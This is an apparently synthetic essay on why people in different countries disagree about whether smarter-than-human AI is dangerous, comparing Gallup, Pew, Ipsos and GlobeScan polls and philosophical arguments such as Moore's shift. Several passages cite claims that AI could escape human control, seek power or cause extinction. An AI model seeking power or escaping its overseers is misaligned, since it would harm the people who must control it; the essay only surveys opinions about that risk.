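# Differences between countries in intuitions about whether AI is dangerous

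## Two intuitions about AI and the claim to common sense

When pollsters ask people whether artificial intelligence (AI) excites them or will bring more good than harm, respondents in China and much of Asia tend to answer more favourably than those in North America and Europe. Writers have often attributed this gap to culture, such as the friendly robots of Japanese comics and cartoons. The gap is relevant to a narrower dispute about machines that would think better than people do, often called superintelligence. Some researchers who build or study AI warn that such machines could escape human control and even cause human extinction, while other people think the warning is absurd.

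People on both sides often treat the question as settled before hearing any arguments. One person hears that companies are trying to build machines smarter than people and finds the danger obvious. Another hears the same news along with a warning, and groups the warning with religious sects' predictions of the end of the world. Each may say that their reaction is only common sense. If the proportions of people who react in these two ways differ between countries, as the surveys seem to suggest, it is unclear which reaction should count as common sense.

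### The danger intuition and the implausibility intuition

An intuition here is a judgement made without argument. The *danger intuition* is that it is dangerous to build agents (systems that act in pursuit of goals) that are smarter than people. The *implausibility intuition* is that AI overpowering or killing humanity is too far-fetched to believe.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith sets out the danger intuition in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Under the heading "Playing with fire", he writes that people should be extremely cautious about creating agents much more intelligent than themselves. He calls this the basic backdrop to much of the concern about existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He would apply the same caution to new biological agents, and he thinks chimpanzees with the option of building humans ought to think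 twice. He also sees a weakness in this picture. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, so greater intelligence does not by itself give one species control over another. He thinks some worry remains because human history shows how thoroughly intelligent agents can remake an environment to suit their own ends.

Others appeal to the reaction more directly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who wrote the standard textbook on AI, describes "the gorilla problem" in a talk to a general audience, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017). The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to a more intelligent species a few million years ago, and he suggests that gorillas would consider this a terrible idea. He describes a "queasy feeling" about making something smarter than one's own species. In an interview, *The Control Problem of Super-Intelligent AI*, he goes further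 and claims that "it doesn't take a genius to realize" that whoever makes something smarter than himself might have a problem.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies current AI and who left Google in 2023, has said that he knows of no case in which less intelligent things control more intelligent ones. Ian Leslie, who quotes the remark in his newsletter *The Ruffian*, objects that Hinton leans very heavily on a simple idea and that people in the field use the word "intelligence" loosely. By August 2025 Hinton had himself named an exception, that a baby controls its mother, and Fortune (2025) reported that he hoped for AI systems with something like a maternal instinct. Taken this way, Hinton's remark is partly an argument, since it generalises from known cases and admits an exception. But it also persuades listeners who have never looked for such cases and are relying on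 intuition.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make a bolder claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the claim, that whoever builds superhuman AI loses control of it by default, as the "one easy call" about an otherwise unpredictable technology. Yudkowsky and Soares expect readers to find the call easy, but they also argue for it at book length rather than relying on intuition alone.

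Explicit statements of the implausibility intuition are harder to find, perhaps because people who think a claim absurd seldom write about it at length. The science journalist John Horgan came close in his introduction to a Scientific American interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He writes that he is perpetually astonished by smart people "who believe things I find preposterous". His examples are the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead, and Yudkowsky, who believes that machines... Horgan breaks off there to let Yudkowsky speak for himself, and he doesn't say exactly which belief he means or argue against it before the interview begins.

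People more often voice the same reaction by calling the whole subject science fiction. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It*. Novelists depicted flying machines and trips to the moon before engineers built them, and H. G. Wells imagined nuclear weapons in a 1914 novel, though he got details wrong, such as having his bomb burn for days. They conclude that how often a subject appears in fiction teaches us little about it. This rebuts one bad reason for disbelief, but it does less for a reader who never had a reason and simply finds the outcome incredible.

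One person can have both intuitions. In This Is Common Sense's *Everyone Dies?* (2026), an American columnist admits that he was worrying about robots taking over on a Friday and was glad by the following Monday to have read a debunking of the idea in the magazine *Reason*. Someone can also doubt that superintelligence is coming and still think it would be dangerous. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport likens talk of containing superintelligence to a bioethics lecture on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus, where the audience would first want to know why anyone expects the dinosaur. His objection concerns whether superintelligence is coming, which leaves open whether it would be dangerous.

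### Intuition, belief, feeling and forecast

People who talk about AI and danger express at least four kinds of attitude, and a single questionnaire can easily run them together.

People reach an intuition without reasoning, though they may find reasons for it afterwards. A typical example is "Making something smarter than ourselves is asking for trouble."

A considered belief rests on reasons that the person has weighed: "I have gone through the ways in which a rogue AI could wipe us out, and each of them would give us warning first." *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in Noema, gives reasons of this kind. It grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence emerges, but disputes that more intelligent species "naturally" exterminate less intelligent ones. It also argues that any path to extinction has checkpoints that would show when the risk was becoming pressing.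 The essay's conclusion resembles the implausibility intuition, but someone who holds it for these reasons should be open to changing their mind if given a good reply, whereas someone who merely finds extinction absurd has offered no reasons to reply to.

A feeling about AI products concerns things already on sale, as in "Chatbots make me nervous" or "I can't wait to try the new assistant". The columnist who welcomed the debunking also writes that he does not want to use AI very much, but nothing about extinction follows from that. AI optimism, meaning a favourable survey answer about AI such as excitement or expected benefit, may reflect only this kind of feeling. It differs from the implausibility intuition, because a person can love chatbots and still think superintelligence is a deadly risk.

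A forecast gives the probability of an event, and ideally a date, as in "There is a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years." Hinton has said almost exactly that, according to *The Problem*, an online statement of the case for alarm. It also quotes him in April 2024 putting the existential threat at more than 50%, with no time limit. Fortune reports that on another occasion he put the chance of a takeover at very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%, a range so wide that it is barely a forecast. This variation is a good reason to distinguish forecasts from intuitions, since Hinton's sense that something smarter than us is hard to control seems to have stayed much the same while his estimates changed.

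### Moore's hands and the Moorean shift

People who find an argument's conclusion incredible may reject the argument even if they can't find a flaw in it. Philosophers associate this move with G. E. Moore (1873–1958), who used it against sceptics who hold that nobody can know that anything exists outside their own mind.

In his 1939 lecture *Proof of an External World*, Moore held up one hand and said "Here is one hand", held up the other and said "and here is another", and concluded that two human hands existed, and therefore that external things existed. He set three conditions for a proof: the premise must differ from the conclusion, the speaker must know the premise to be true, and the conclusion must follow from it. He thought he had met all three. He conceded that he could not prove the premise, because he would first have to prove that he was not dreaming, but he maintained that "I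 can know things, which I cannot prove."

Commentators still disagree about the purpose of the lecture. *The Point of Moore's Proof* (2019) cites one reading of it as a failed refutation of idealism, the doctrine that reality is mental, and another in which Moore was being ironic and meant that nobody needs such a proof. Moore's reasoning against the sceptic is clearer in his paper "Four Forms of Scepticism". Bertrand Russell had argued that Moore could not know for certain that the object in front of him was a pencil. Moore found four assumptions behind this argument and agreed with three of them. But he wrote that he was more certain that he knew it was a pencil than that any one of the four was true, let alone all four.

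Lecture notes from the University of Hong Kong set the sceptic's argument beside Moore's. The sceptic reasons that if I don't know that I am not dreaming, I don't know that I have hands; I don't know that I am not dreaming; so I don't know that I have hands. Moore reasons that I do know that I have hands, and so I must know that I am not dreaming. In general form:

- If P, then Q. P. So Q.
- If P, then Q. Not Q. So not P.

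Both forms are valid and start from the same conditional, so the choice between them depends on whether P or not-Q is more credible. To make a *Moorean shift* is to reject a premise because it is less credible than the denial of the argument's conclusion. According to the Hong Kong notes, a good answer to scepticism should also explain what is wrong with the sceptic's argument and why it sometimes seems sound. A Moorean shift alone explains neither.

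The case for alarm about AI fits the pattern well. John Hawthorne and his co-authors, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, analyse an argument with two premises, which someone with the implausibility intuition can turn round:

- If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. They will become extremely powerful. So they will destroy humanity.
- If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity. They will not destroy humanity. So they will not become extremely powerful.

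Few sceptics want that last conclusion, and they can avoid it by keeping the prediction that AI will become powerful and giving up the conditional. A Moorean shift shows only that something in the argument is false, so a person who relies purely on it need not say what. This can exasperate an opponent. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), Yudkowsky pressed the economist Bryan Caplan to say why he was not worried about a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. Yudkowsky asked whether Caplan thought that it would not be nasty enough to be dangerous even if it were smarter than us, or thought so only of a machine of about human intelligence.

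*The basic case for doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, has four steps: people will build superintelligent AI, it will pursue long-term goals, nobody will manage to give it the right goals, and an AI of that kind will kill everyone or do something similarly bad. The essay's defence is that none of the steps is obviously wrong. A sceptic can accept this and still dismiss the conclusion, but she must have substantial doubt about at least one step. Suppose she gives the conclusion a probability of 1%. The steps together imply the conclusion, so she can give all four together a probability of at most 1%, and the probabilities she gives to each step being false must add up to at least 99%. That is an average of about 25% per step, so she must think at least one step has roughly a one-in-four chance or more of being false.

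Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer, recommends something close to a Moorean shift in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He imagines visitors in funny robes who make an irrefutable case that a UFO is coming. On what he calls the inside view, you weigh their arguments and end up convinced. On the outside view, you notice the robes and the remote compound and conclude that you are dealing with a cult. Moore compares only how credible propositions are, whereas Cegłowski also counts the believers' appearance as evidence. He also raises several ordinary objections, including that the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who lay around playing video games, so a brilliant machine might not do much either.

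The danger intuition can drive a shift too. Cegłowski claims only that an idle machine is possible, but someone could harden his point into a proof of safety, and someone else could reverse it:

- If very intelligent machines would have no interest in power, building agents smarter than people is not dangerous. They would have no interest in power. So building them is not dangerous.
- If very intelligent machines would have no interest in power, building agents smarter than people is not dangerous. Building them is dangerous. So some very intelligent machines would have an interest in power.

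### Why it matters whether everyone agrees

Moore's shift looks reasonable largely because nobody in the lecture hall doubted that he had hands. He told his audience about one of his premises, "in this case you all know it too." Without that agreement, "I am more certain of this than of that" only describes one person's certainty. Moore ended the passage about the pencil by asking how anyone is to decide which of the two things it is rational to be most certain of.

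Universal agreement would partly answer the question. A *common-sense datum* is a proposition that people use as a fixed starting point because ordinary people everywhere supposedly accept it, and anyone who argues against it carries the burden of proof. Either side of the AI dispute would benefit from having one. If everyone found it obvious that building agents smarter than people is dangerous, the companies trying to build them would owe the public a justification, and a clever argument for safety would only make people suspect that it contained a mistake. If everyone found the warnings absurd, people could reject the case for alarm without finding its faulty step, just as Moore did not need to refute Descartes before trusting that he had hands.

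In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares advises people who worry about AI to speak of it as "an obvious serious threat", because listeners notice shame and confidence, and to remember how straightforward and widely supported the key points are. One commenter replies that treating a belief as obvious is a mistake when the audience does not find it obvious, because listeners will wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots. He adds that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than "the AI might want to take our stuff". Soares answers that he does not want anyone to feign a belief that the danger is obvious. His main evidence that people are ready to hear the message is the warm reception of his book among early readers, including five of the seven national security professionals whom he and Yudkowsky approached. But almost everyone he names is American, so their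 reactions are weak evidence of how people in Shanghai or Jakarta would receive the warning.

If most people in one country find it obvious that smarter-than-human AI is dangerous, and most people in another do not, then neither the intuition that it is dangerous nor the intuition that the danger is implausible seems fit to be a shared starting point. Anyone who learns that they would probably have had the opposite reaction if they had grown up elsewhere has some reason to ask whether their reaction has anything to do with AI.

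## What people in different countries say about AI

Four polling organisations have asked the public about AI in thirty or more countries since 2025, using different questions. Gallup asked people which emotions AI gives them and whether it will help or harm. The Pew Research Center asked whether the spread of AI in daily life leaves them more concerned or more excited. Ipsos asked whether they agreed with statements, for instance that AI products make them nervous. GlobeScan asked how serious a problem the dangers of AI are. All four found differences between countries that are much too large to be sampling error, but some countries that rank among the most worried in one poll rank among the least worried in another.

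### Gallup and the "worried West"

The largest gap appears in Gallup's results. Gallup worked with Microsoft to add questions about AI to its 2026 World Poll, which will eventually cover about 140 countries, and published results for the first 37 in September 2026. Diego-Rosell (2026) reported in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that optimism outweighed concern across these countries, though worry was high in Western ones. Gallup interviewed at least 1,000 people in each country, with a margin of error between 2.2 and 4.9 percentage points (Cave, *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*, New York Times).

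On average, 72% of respondents said they felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41% said they felt worried, sad or angry. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must have reported both kinds of feelings. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 countries, but less common in the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

Curiosity accounts for much of the positive total. Across the 37 countries, the median was 64% for curiosity, 39% for happiness and 34% for excitement, according to *Gli americani hanno paura dell'AI, ma la usano*, an Italian article on the results in Punto Informatico. Curiosity was the most common emotion in 29 countries. Gallup counts it as positive, but people can be curious about something they think is deadly, as many are about sharks, so the 72% probably overstates how many people welcome AI.

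The countries differ more in what they expect from AI than in how they feel about it. In China 93% of respondents thought that AI would help, as did more than 90% in Vietnam and more than two-thirds in Nigeria, Israel and Singapore. In the US only 36% did, just above Egypt and Bangladesh. According to Punto Informatico, the question was whether AI would help the respondents' country, but according to Cave, it was whether AI would improve daily life. The difference matters because Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, says that people in the worried Western countries tend to think that AI might be good for the individual but is less likely to be good for their country.

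Gallup surveyed 37 countries, including seven rich Western ones that it calls the "worried West". Among people who had heard of AI, the share who said they were worried was 74% in the US, 67% in the Netherlands, 64% in Canada, 63% in Britain, 61% in New Zealand, 60% in Ireland and 57% in Malta. These seven countries ranked first through sixth and eighth.

Gallup calls the relationship between AI use and worry a paradox. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that in most of the world, countries where more people use AI also have more people who feel good about it. In the worried Western countries, people use AI a great deal but still worry. Only 32% of Americans have never tried it, compared with a median of 57% across the 37 countries. Yet within almost every country, including the worried ones, the heaviest users are the least anxious. In the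 US, 68% of daily users worry about AI, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who have never tried it.

Diego-Rosell told Gault that Gallup cannot tell whether using AI calms people or calm people are readier to use it. Use is also a poor predictor of a country's optimism. China, Singapore and Israel have larger shares of daily users than the US. Vietnam's share is 12%, compared with 23% in the US, yet it is among the most hopeful countries in the poll.

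Some people who are hopeful about AI do not trust its answers. The median share who trusted AI to give accurate information was 36%, and a majority did so only in Israel, Vietnam, China and Nigeria. In 35 of the 37 countries, more people thought that AI would help their country than trusted its answers. This suggests that some optimists are judging where AI is heading, or what it will do for the economy, more than the chatbots they have used.

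Diego-Rosell said that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon", though he had not yet seen results for France or Germany. Those results matter because five of the seven Western countries in Gallup's sample are mainly English-speaking, and English is an official language in a sixth, Malta. Only the Dutch results can show whether the worry is Western or specific to the English-speaking world.

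A smaller survey gives some reason to suspect that the countries Gallup calls Western differ among themselves. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a poll in nine countries in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI already harms society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% of respondents were neutral about AI's merits or said that they did not know. Left-wing hostility to AI was also found mainly in the United States and Britain.

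Egypt and Palestine fit neither description. Diego-Rosell tentatively suggests that people who already live with a lot of stress and worry may carry some of it into their answers about AI, though he says the data cannot separate general worry from worry about AI.

### Pew's results, without China

Pew's figures look quite different. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Respondents have to choose one answer, whereas Gallup's respondents could report several feelings.

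In 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. A median of 34% were more concerned, 42% felt both equally, and 16% were more excited (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *Concern and excitement about AI*). About half of adults were more concerned than excited in the US, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. That share was lowest in South Korea (16%) and India (19%), according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). "More excited" was not the most common answer in any of the 25 countries.

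Pew widened the survey to 37 countries in 2026. It interviewed 42,151 adults in 36 of them between 8 February and 13 May, and surveyed Americans separately in February and June. A median of 37% were mainly concerned, and 41% were equally concerned and excited. Pew names Israel as the only country where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. In South Korea, however, 21% were mainly excited and 61% felt both equally, so at most about 18% were mainly concerned. Pew presumably considers that gap too small to count as a lead.

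Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) does not cover China or Vietnam, the two countries where Gallup found the most hope. It covers 18 high-income countries, 18 middle-income countries, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem, which Pew left out of its comparison by income. China was not in Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries either, so Pew's results cannot be used to check the 93% figure for China.

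Pew does cover much of the rest of Asia, including India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Pakistan, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand. Comparing rich and poorer countries, it found a modest difference in concern and almost none in excitement:

| Median share of adults | 18 high-income countries | 18 middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 40% | 31% |
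| More excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs | 55% | 36% |
| Not sure about its effect on jobs | 22% | 34% |
| Expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |
| Have heard nothing at all about AI | 9% | 28% |

People in the poorer countries were less concerned than people in the rich ones, but they were no more excited. Gallup's results alone would lead a reader to expect a large difference in excitement. Instead, more people in the poorer countries seem to have chosen the mixed category or given no answer. This may be partly because many of them knew little about AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026), 53% of adults in Singapore have heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 4% in Bangladesh. If people have heard nothing about AI, their lack of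 concern is little evidence that they disbelieve warnings about it.

Pew found that expectations about jobs and inequality follow national income fairly closely, while general concern and excitement follow it much less. In 34 of the 37 countries, more people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs than to increase it. About seven in ten or more expected a reduction in Australia, South Korea and the US, while people in Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines were less likely to. Wealthy Singapore is an exception. On inequality, 46% of Americans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, compared with 13% of Colombians. No more than a quarter of adults in any country expected AI to narrow it. South Koreans were among the most pessimistic about both jobs and inequality but among the least likely to call themselves mainly concerned, so whether a country counts as optimistic can depend on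 which of Pew's questions is used.

Differences within a country can be as large as those between countries. In Greece in 2025, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35. This 41-point gap is larger than the gap of about 34 points between the US and South Korea, the most and least concerned of the 25 countries surveyed. In the same survey, 20% of Greeks who were online almost constantly were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of those who went online less often. In Britain, 47% of women were mainly concerned, compared with 32% of men.

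Within a country, people who have heard more about AI tend to have a better opinion of it. Among South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI, 39% were mainly excited in 2025, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. In Germany in 2026, 26% of those who had heard a lot were mainly concerned and 15% mainly excited, compared with 41% and 8% of everyone else. The relationship reverses when whole countries are compared, because people in rich countries have heard more about AI than people in poorer ones but are more concerned about it. Gallup's findings on use show a similar reversal.

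### Before and after ChatGPT

Americans were uneasy about AI before most of them had used a chatbot. Pew first asked them whether they were mainly concerned or mainly excited about AI in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) puts the ratio of mainly concerned to mainly excited people at about two to one in 2021 and more than five to one in June 2026, when 52% were mainly concerned and 9% mainly excited. Pew worded the question slightly differently in 2021, when it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave a short definition with recognising speech and pictures as examples. This may explain some of the change, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

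The longest series for other countries comes from Ipsos, which has run its AI Monitor every year since 2022. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation by Stanford University's institute HAI, notes that the list of countries has changed from year to year, so small movements in the average may only reflect which countries were included. In the 2025 wave, Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April. The share who said that AI products and services made them nervous rose by two points in a year to 52%, and the share expressing optimism also rose. Ipsos asks about nervousness and excitement separately, so both can rise at once.

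Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the New Zealand edition of the 2026 results for 32 countries, reports a large, sudden shift in attitudes between the 2022 and 2023 survey waves, which it attributes to the arrival of ChatGPT. The average answer has changed little since. Models improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, but respondents seem to have formed a view of AI when they first heard about chatbots and mostly kept it.

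Pew's country results show larger recent changes than Ipsos's averages. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults who were mainly concerned about AI rose by nine points in Sweden, eight in Poland, seven in the Netherlands, six in Hungary and four in Australia, all high-income countries. If other polls find the same, continental Europe is moving towards the American level of concern. The rise in Pew's median from 34% to 37% is weaker evidence of change, because Pew added twelve countries in 2026 and the two medians cover different groups of countries.

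Young people account for part of the rise in concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) shows that the share of Swedes under 35 who were mainly concerned rose from 24% in 2025 to 45% in 2026, while the share among Swedes aged 50 and over rose from 36% to 43%. In the US, the share among adults under 35 rose from 40% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Concern also rose among young adults in Poland, Brazil, Australia and Japan. The 21-point rise among young Swedes is about as large as the difference between many pairs of countries, and it happened in one year, which is too fast to be caused by a national culture that takes generations to form.

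The wording of a question can also change survey results a great deal within one country. Roser collected five surveys of random samples of Americans, and in every one more people were negative about AI than positive. Only 9% chose the positive answer in the surveys by Pew and by Gallup with Bentley University, which both offered a middle option. In a Quinnipiac poll in March 2026, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm and 55% expected more harm than good. Because the American figure depends so much on the question, we learn almost nothing by comparing one pollster's figure for the United States with another's for China. Comparisons are safer when the same pollster asked the same question in both countries, though they still have problems.

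Some of the optimism about AI attributed to Asia comes from treating an expectation of change as a favorable view. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) describes Southeast Asian countries as among the world's most optimistic about AI, and reports that more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect it to change their lives profoundly in the next three to five years. People who think AI is dangerous would also expect profound change, so the figure is evidence that people in these countries take AI seriously, but it doesn't show on its own that they are pleased about it.

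### Young people and the dangers of AI

GlobeScan, a research consultancy, asked more directly about danger. It read out a list of possible global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence", and asked whether each was very serious, somewhat serious, not very serious or not at all serious. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* reports the results for 33 markets. The main contrast is between the US, where 40% called the dangers very serious, and China, where 13% did.

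These figures cover only Gen Z, roughly the generation born from the late 1990s onwards. GlobeScan did the survey in July and August 2025, though it published its analysis later. It questioned 31,960 people of all ages online, or about 970 per market, so the Gen Z group in each country probably contains a few hundred people at most. Gaps of three or four points between countries therefore mean little, but the difference between 40% and 13% is far too big to be noise.

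The table compares GlobeScan's figures for ten countries with results from other pollsters' surveys of adults of all ages. The last columns draw on several questions, so they cannot be used to rank the countries.

| Country | Gen Z calling the dangers of AI "very serious" (GlobeScan, 2025) | Adults in another poll | Poll and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 52% more concerned than excited | Pew 2026, in Roser |
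| India | 40% | 19% more concerned than excited | Pew 2025, in Axios |
| Britain | 30% | 63% of those aware of AI worried | Gallup 2026, in Punto Informatico |
| Canada | 27% | 64% of those aware of AI worried | Gallup 2026, in Punto Informatico |
| Brazil | 23% | About half more concerned than excited | Pew 2025, in Poushter and colleagues |
| South Korea | 21% | 16% more concerned than excited | Pew 2025, in Axios |
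| Vietnam | 19% | More than 90% expect AI to improve daily life | Gallup 2026, in Cave |
| Netherlands | 16% | 67% of those aware of AI worried | Gallup 2026, in Punto Informatico |
| China | 13% | 93% expect AI to help their country | Gallup 2026, in Punto Informatico |
| Italy | 13% | About half more concerned than excited | Pew 2025, in Poushter and colleagues |

Surveys consistently place the US among the more worried countries and China among the less worried, but the positions of other countries vary from survey to survey. The Dutch are second only to Americans in Gallup's ranking for worry, but few young Dutch people call the dangers very serious. Italy tied with the US as the most concerned country in Pew's 2025 survey but is level with China in GlobeScan's. India showed almost the least concern in Pew's survey and the most alarm in GlobeScan's.

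Age explains some of this, since young adults in many countries are less concerned than their elders. But it can't explain India's results, because young Indians would have to be far more alarmed than everyone else. The wording of the questions probably matters more. GlobeScan's phrase "the dangers of AI" makes people think about what could go wrong, while Pew's question mentions daily life and lets them say they are both concerned and excited. Someone who enjoys using AI every day but believes it is very dangerous would count as alarmed in GlobeScan's survey and as mixed, or even excited, in Pew's. Such people may be more common in India than in Italy.

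### Why "East against West" is a poor description

In GlobeScan's survey, the share of young people who call the dangers of AI very serious varies more within Asia than within Europe. Japan and Thailand have the lowest share of any country, at 12%, while India ties with the US for the highest, at 40%. Indonesia is at 39%, Singapore matches Britain at 30%, and South Korea and Vietnam are near the 20% found in Spain and Portugal. Coming from Asia therefore does not predict whether a respondent is more or less alarmed than a European. Within Europe, the share ranges from 13% in Italy to 31% in Poland.

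India is the hardest country to classify as optimistic or worried about AI. Google reports that in a survey it commissioned, 69% of Indians were more excited about the possibilities of AI than concerned about its risks, compared with 33% of Americans. Mexico was also at 69%. Yet Indians, at least young ones, are no less likely than Americans to call AI's dangers very serious. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that Asians simply have a more favorable view of machines.

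Japan is usually described as friendly towards robots in such accounts, and GlobeScan's 12% fits that. But Pew Research Center finds that young Japanese adults became more concerned about AI between 2025 and 2026. More than half of Japanese adults have heard or read a lot about AI, one of the largest shares in Pew's survey, so ignorance of the subject is unlikely to explain the low alarm that GlobeScan found.

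Opinion in Latin America is just as mixed. Mexicans are enthusiastic in Google's survey. In a poll on AI's effects on society that GZERO Media (2026) reported in June, Brazil had the fourth-largest margin of hopeful people over pessimists, behind Nigeria, Vietnam and India. But Brazil was one of the five most concerned countries in Pew's 2025 survey, and young Brazilians have grown more concerned since. Between 28% and 33% of young people in Mexico, Argentina, Colombia and Peru call the dangers of AI very serious, about the same share as among young Britons.

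The most hopeful countries outside Asia differ in region and religion. Israel is rich and closely tied to Western science and business, and it is the only country where Pew found more excitement than concern. Most Israelis also told Gallup that they trust AI's answers. Nigeria is poorer, and a majority of people there trust AI and more than two-thirds expect it to improve life. It was also the most positive country in the poll that GZERO Media reported. The most negative countries in that poll were the US and Canada, followed by France, Britain and Germany. This fits Gallup's picture of a worried West better than it fits GlobeScan's low figure for young French people, 18%.

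Britain is one of the few countries where different pollsters agree closely. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that AI products and services made 62% of Britons nervous, compared with an average of 50% across the 32 countries in that wave of the AI Monitor, and excited 29% of Britons. Gallup found that 63% of Britons who know of AI were worried about it. Worry in the English-speaking countries therefore shows up under several question wordings. So does optimism in Vietnam and Nigeria, and China has so far been hopeful in both of the surveys cited here that include it. For most countries between these extremes, whether people appear optimistic about AI depends on the pollster, the respondents' ages and exactly what the question asked about.

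## How far the surveys ask about machines smarter than people

Pollsters mostly ask about AI as people encounter it now, on their phones, at work and in the news. People can like chatbots and still fear superintelligence, so optimism about AI in China or Vietnam is compatible with the intuition that smarter-than-human AI is dangerous. Likewise, people in the US or Britain can worry about losing their jobs to AI and still think it implausible that AI could cause human extinction.

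Academic studies also rarely ask about machines smarter than people. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI from 2011 onwards in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*. They were somewhat surprised to find that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental work, was "almost absent from the empirical studies". More than a quarter of the studies concerned the US, while about 15 dealt with Japan and 14 each with India and South Korea. These studies therefore offer little evidence of what Koreans, for example, think about superintelligence.

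The wording of a question seems to affect the answers a lot. According to Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey*, 51% of people in one Ipsos poll had confidence in "narrow" AI, such as translation tools and spam filters, but confidence dropped when they heard the terms "artificial general intelligence" or "super intelligence". The magazine attributes the drop to "dystopian visions of machines beyond human control", though some respondents may have distrusted an unfamiliar phrase. Either way, people who answer favourably about AI would probably be less favourable about AI that is smarter than they are.

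### South Korea's split answers

Answers to a general question about AI can be a poor guide to particular fears. In Pew's 2026 survey, South Koreans were about as pessimistic as Americans about jobs and inequality, but far fewer were mainly concerned about AI (at most about 18%, compared with 52% of Americans).

Pew Research Center does not explain why so few South Koreans are mainly concerned about AI when many expect it to cause widespread job losses. They may expect the losses to fall on other people, or think that cheaper goods and better medicine will make up for them. Respondents to Pew's general question can weigh all their fears about AI against all their hopes for it, so two people with the same fears can give different answers. If an expectation as concrete as widespread job loss leaves so few South Koreans mainly concerned, a belief that superhuman AI would be dangerous could also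 be common there without raising that figure much. Pew's result is therefore poor evidence that South Koreans lack the intuition that AI is dangerous.

American concern about AI is equally hard to interpret. Liberals in the US are 31 points more likely than conservatives to expect AI to increase inequality, and 56% of Americans under 35 expect this, compared with 38% of those aged 50 and over. Much of the concern about AI that Pew records in the US may be about wages and wealth, so a pollster could find that most Americans worry about AI even if hardly any of them had considered whether it might kill them.

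### What people pictured when Gallup asked about AI

In November and December 2025, Gallup tested draft questions about AI before using them in its global survey. Local interviewers discussed the questions with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain, some of whom used AI and some of whom did not. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, reports that when interviewers asked what AI meant, people generally talked about chatbots and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the prediction systems that businesses use. Some South Africans said "ChatGPT" when they meant any AI tool.

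Gallup also tested an abstract definition, that AI lets computers or other devices do things that usually require human thinking. This definition confused people more than it helped them. The final questionnaire instead defines AI by its common uses, such as writing text, making images and answering questions, and names tools that people in each country are likely to know.

Describing AI by its current uses was sensible for a poll about current technology, but it ties the answers to that technology. The 93% of Chinese respondents who told Gallup that AI would help were answering a questionnaire that presented AI as tools for writing, drawing and answering questions, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would regard a machine smarter than its makers. The abstract definition would have come closer to covering such a machine, but people found it hard to follow, and a pollster who asks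 about superintelligence in 140 countries should expect the same problem.

The draft question that drew the most thoughtful answers asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future. Participants refused to choose. A woman in India said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried", and a British participant was worried about jobs for people early in their careers but less worried personally. Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling.

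One South African in these interviews was proud of ChatGPT and called it the 15th employee of his company. He was uneasy about unemployment in his country, and he also said "This thing is gonna kill us", because a system that knows how people think knows their weaknesses. This is close to the danger intuition. Gallup's final questions would let him say he is both happy and worried, but the results would not distinguish his fear of being killed from another person's fear of being laid off. An Indian participant, by contrast, thought AI might become better in future but for now could "even ruin lives". Both would count as worried, but only the South African's worry resembles the one that Carlsmith and Yudkowsky write about.

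### Loss of control and extinction in several countries

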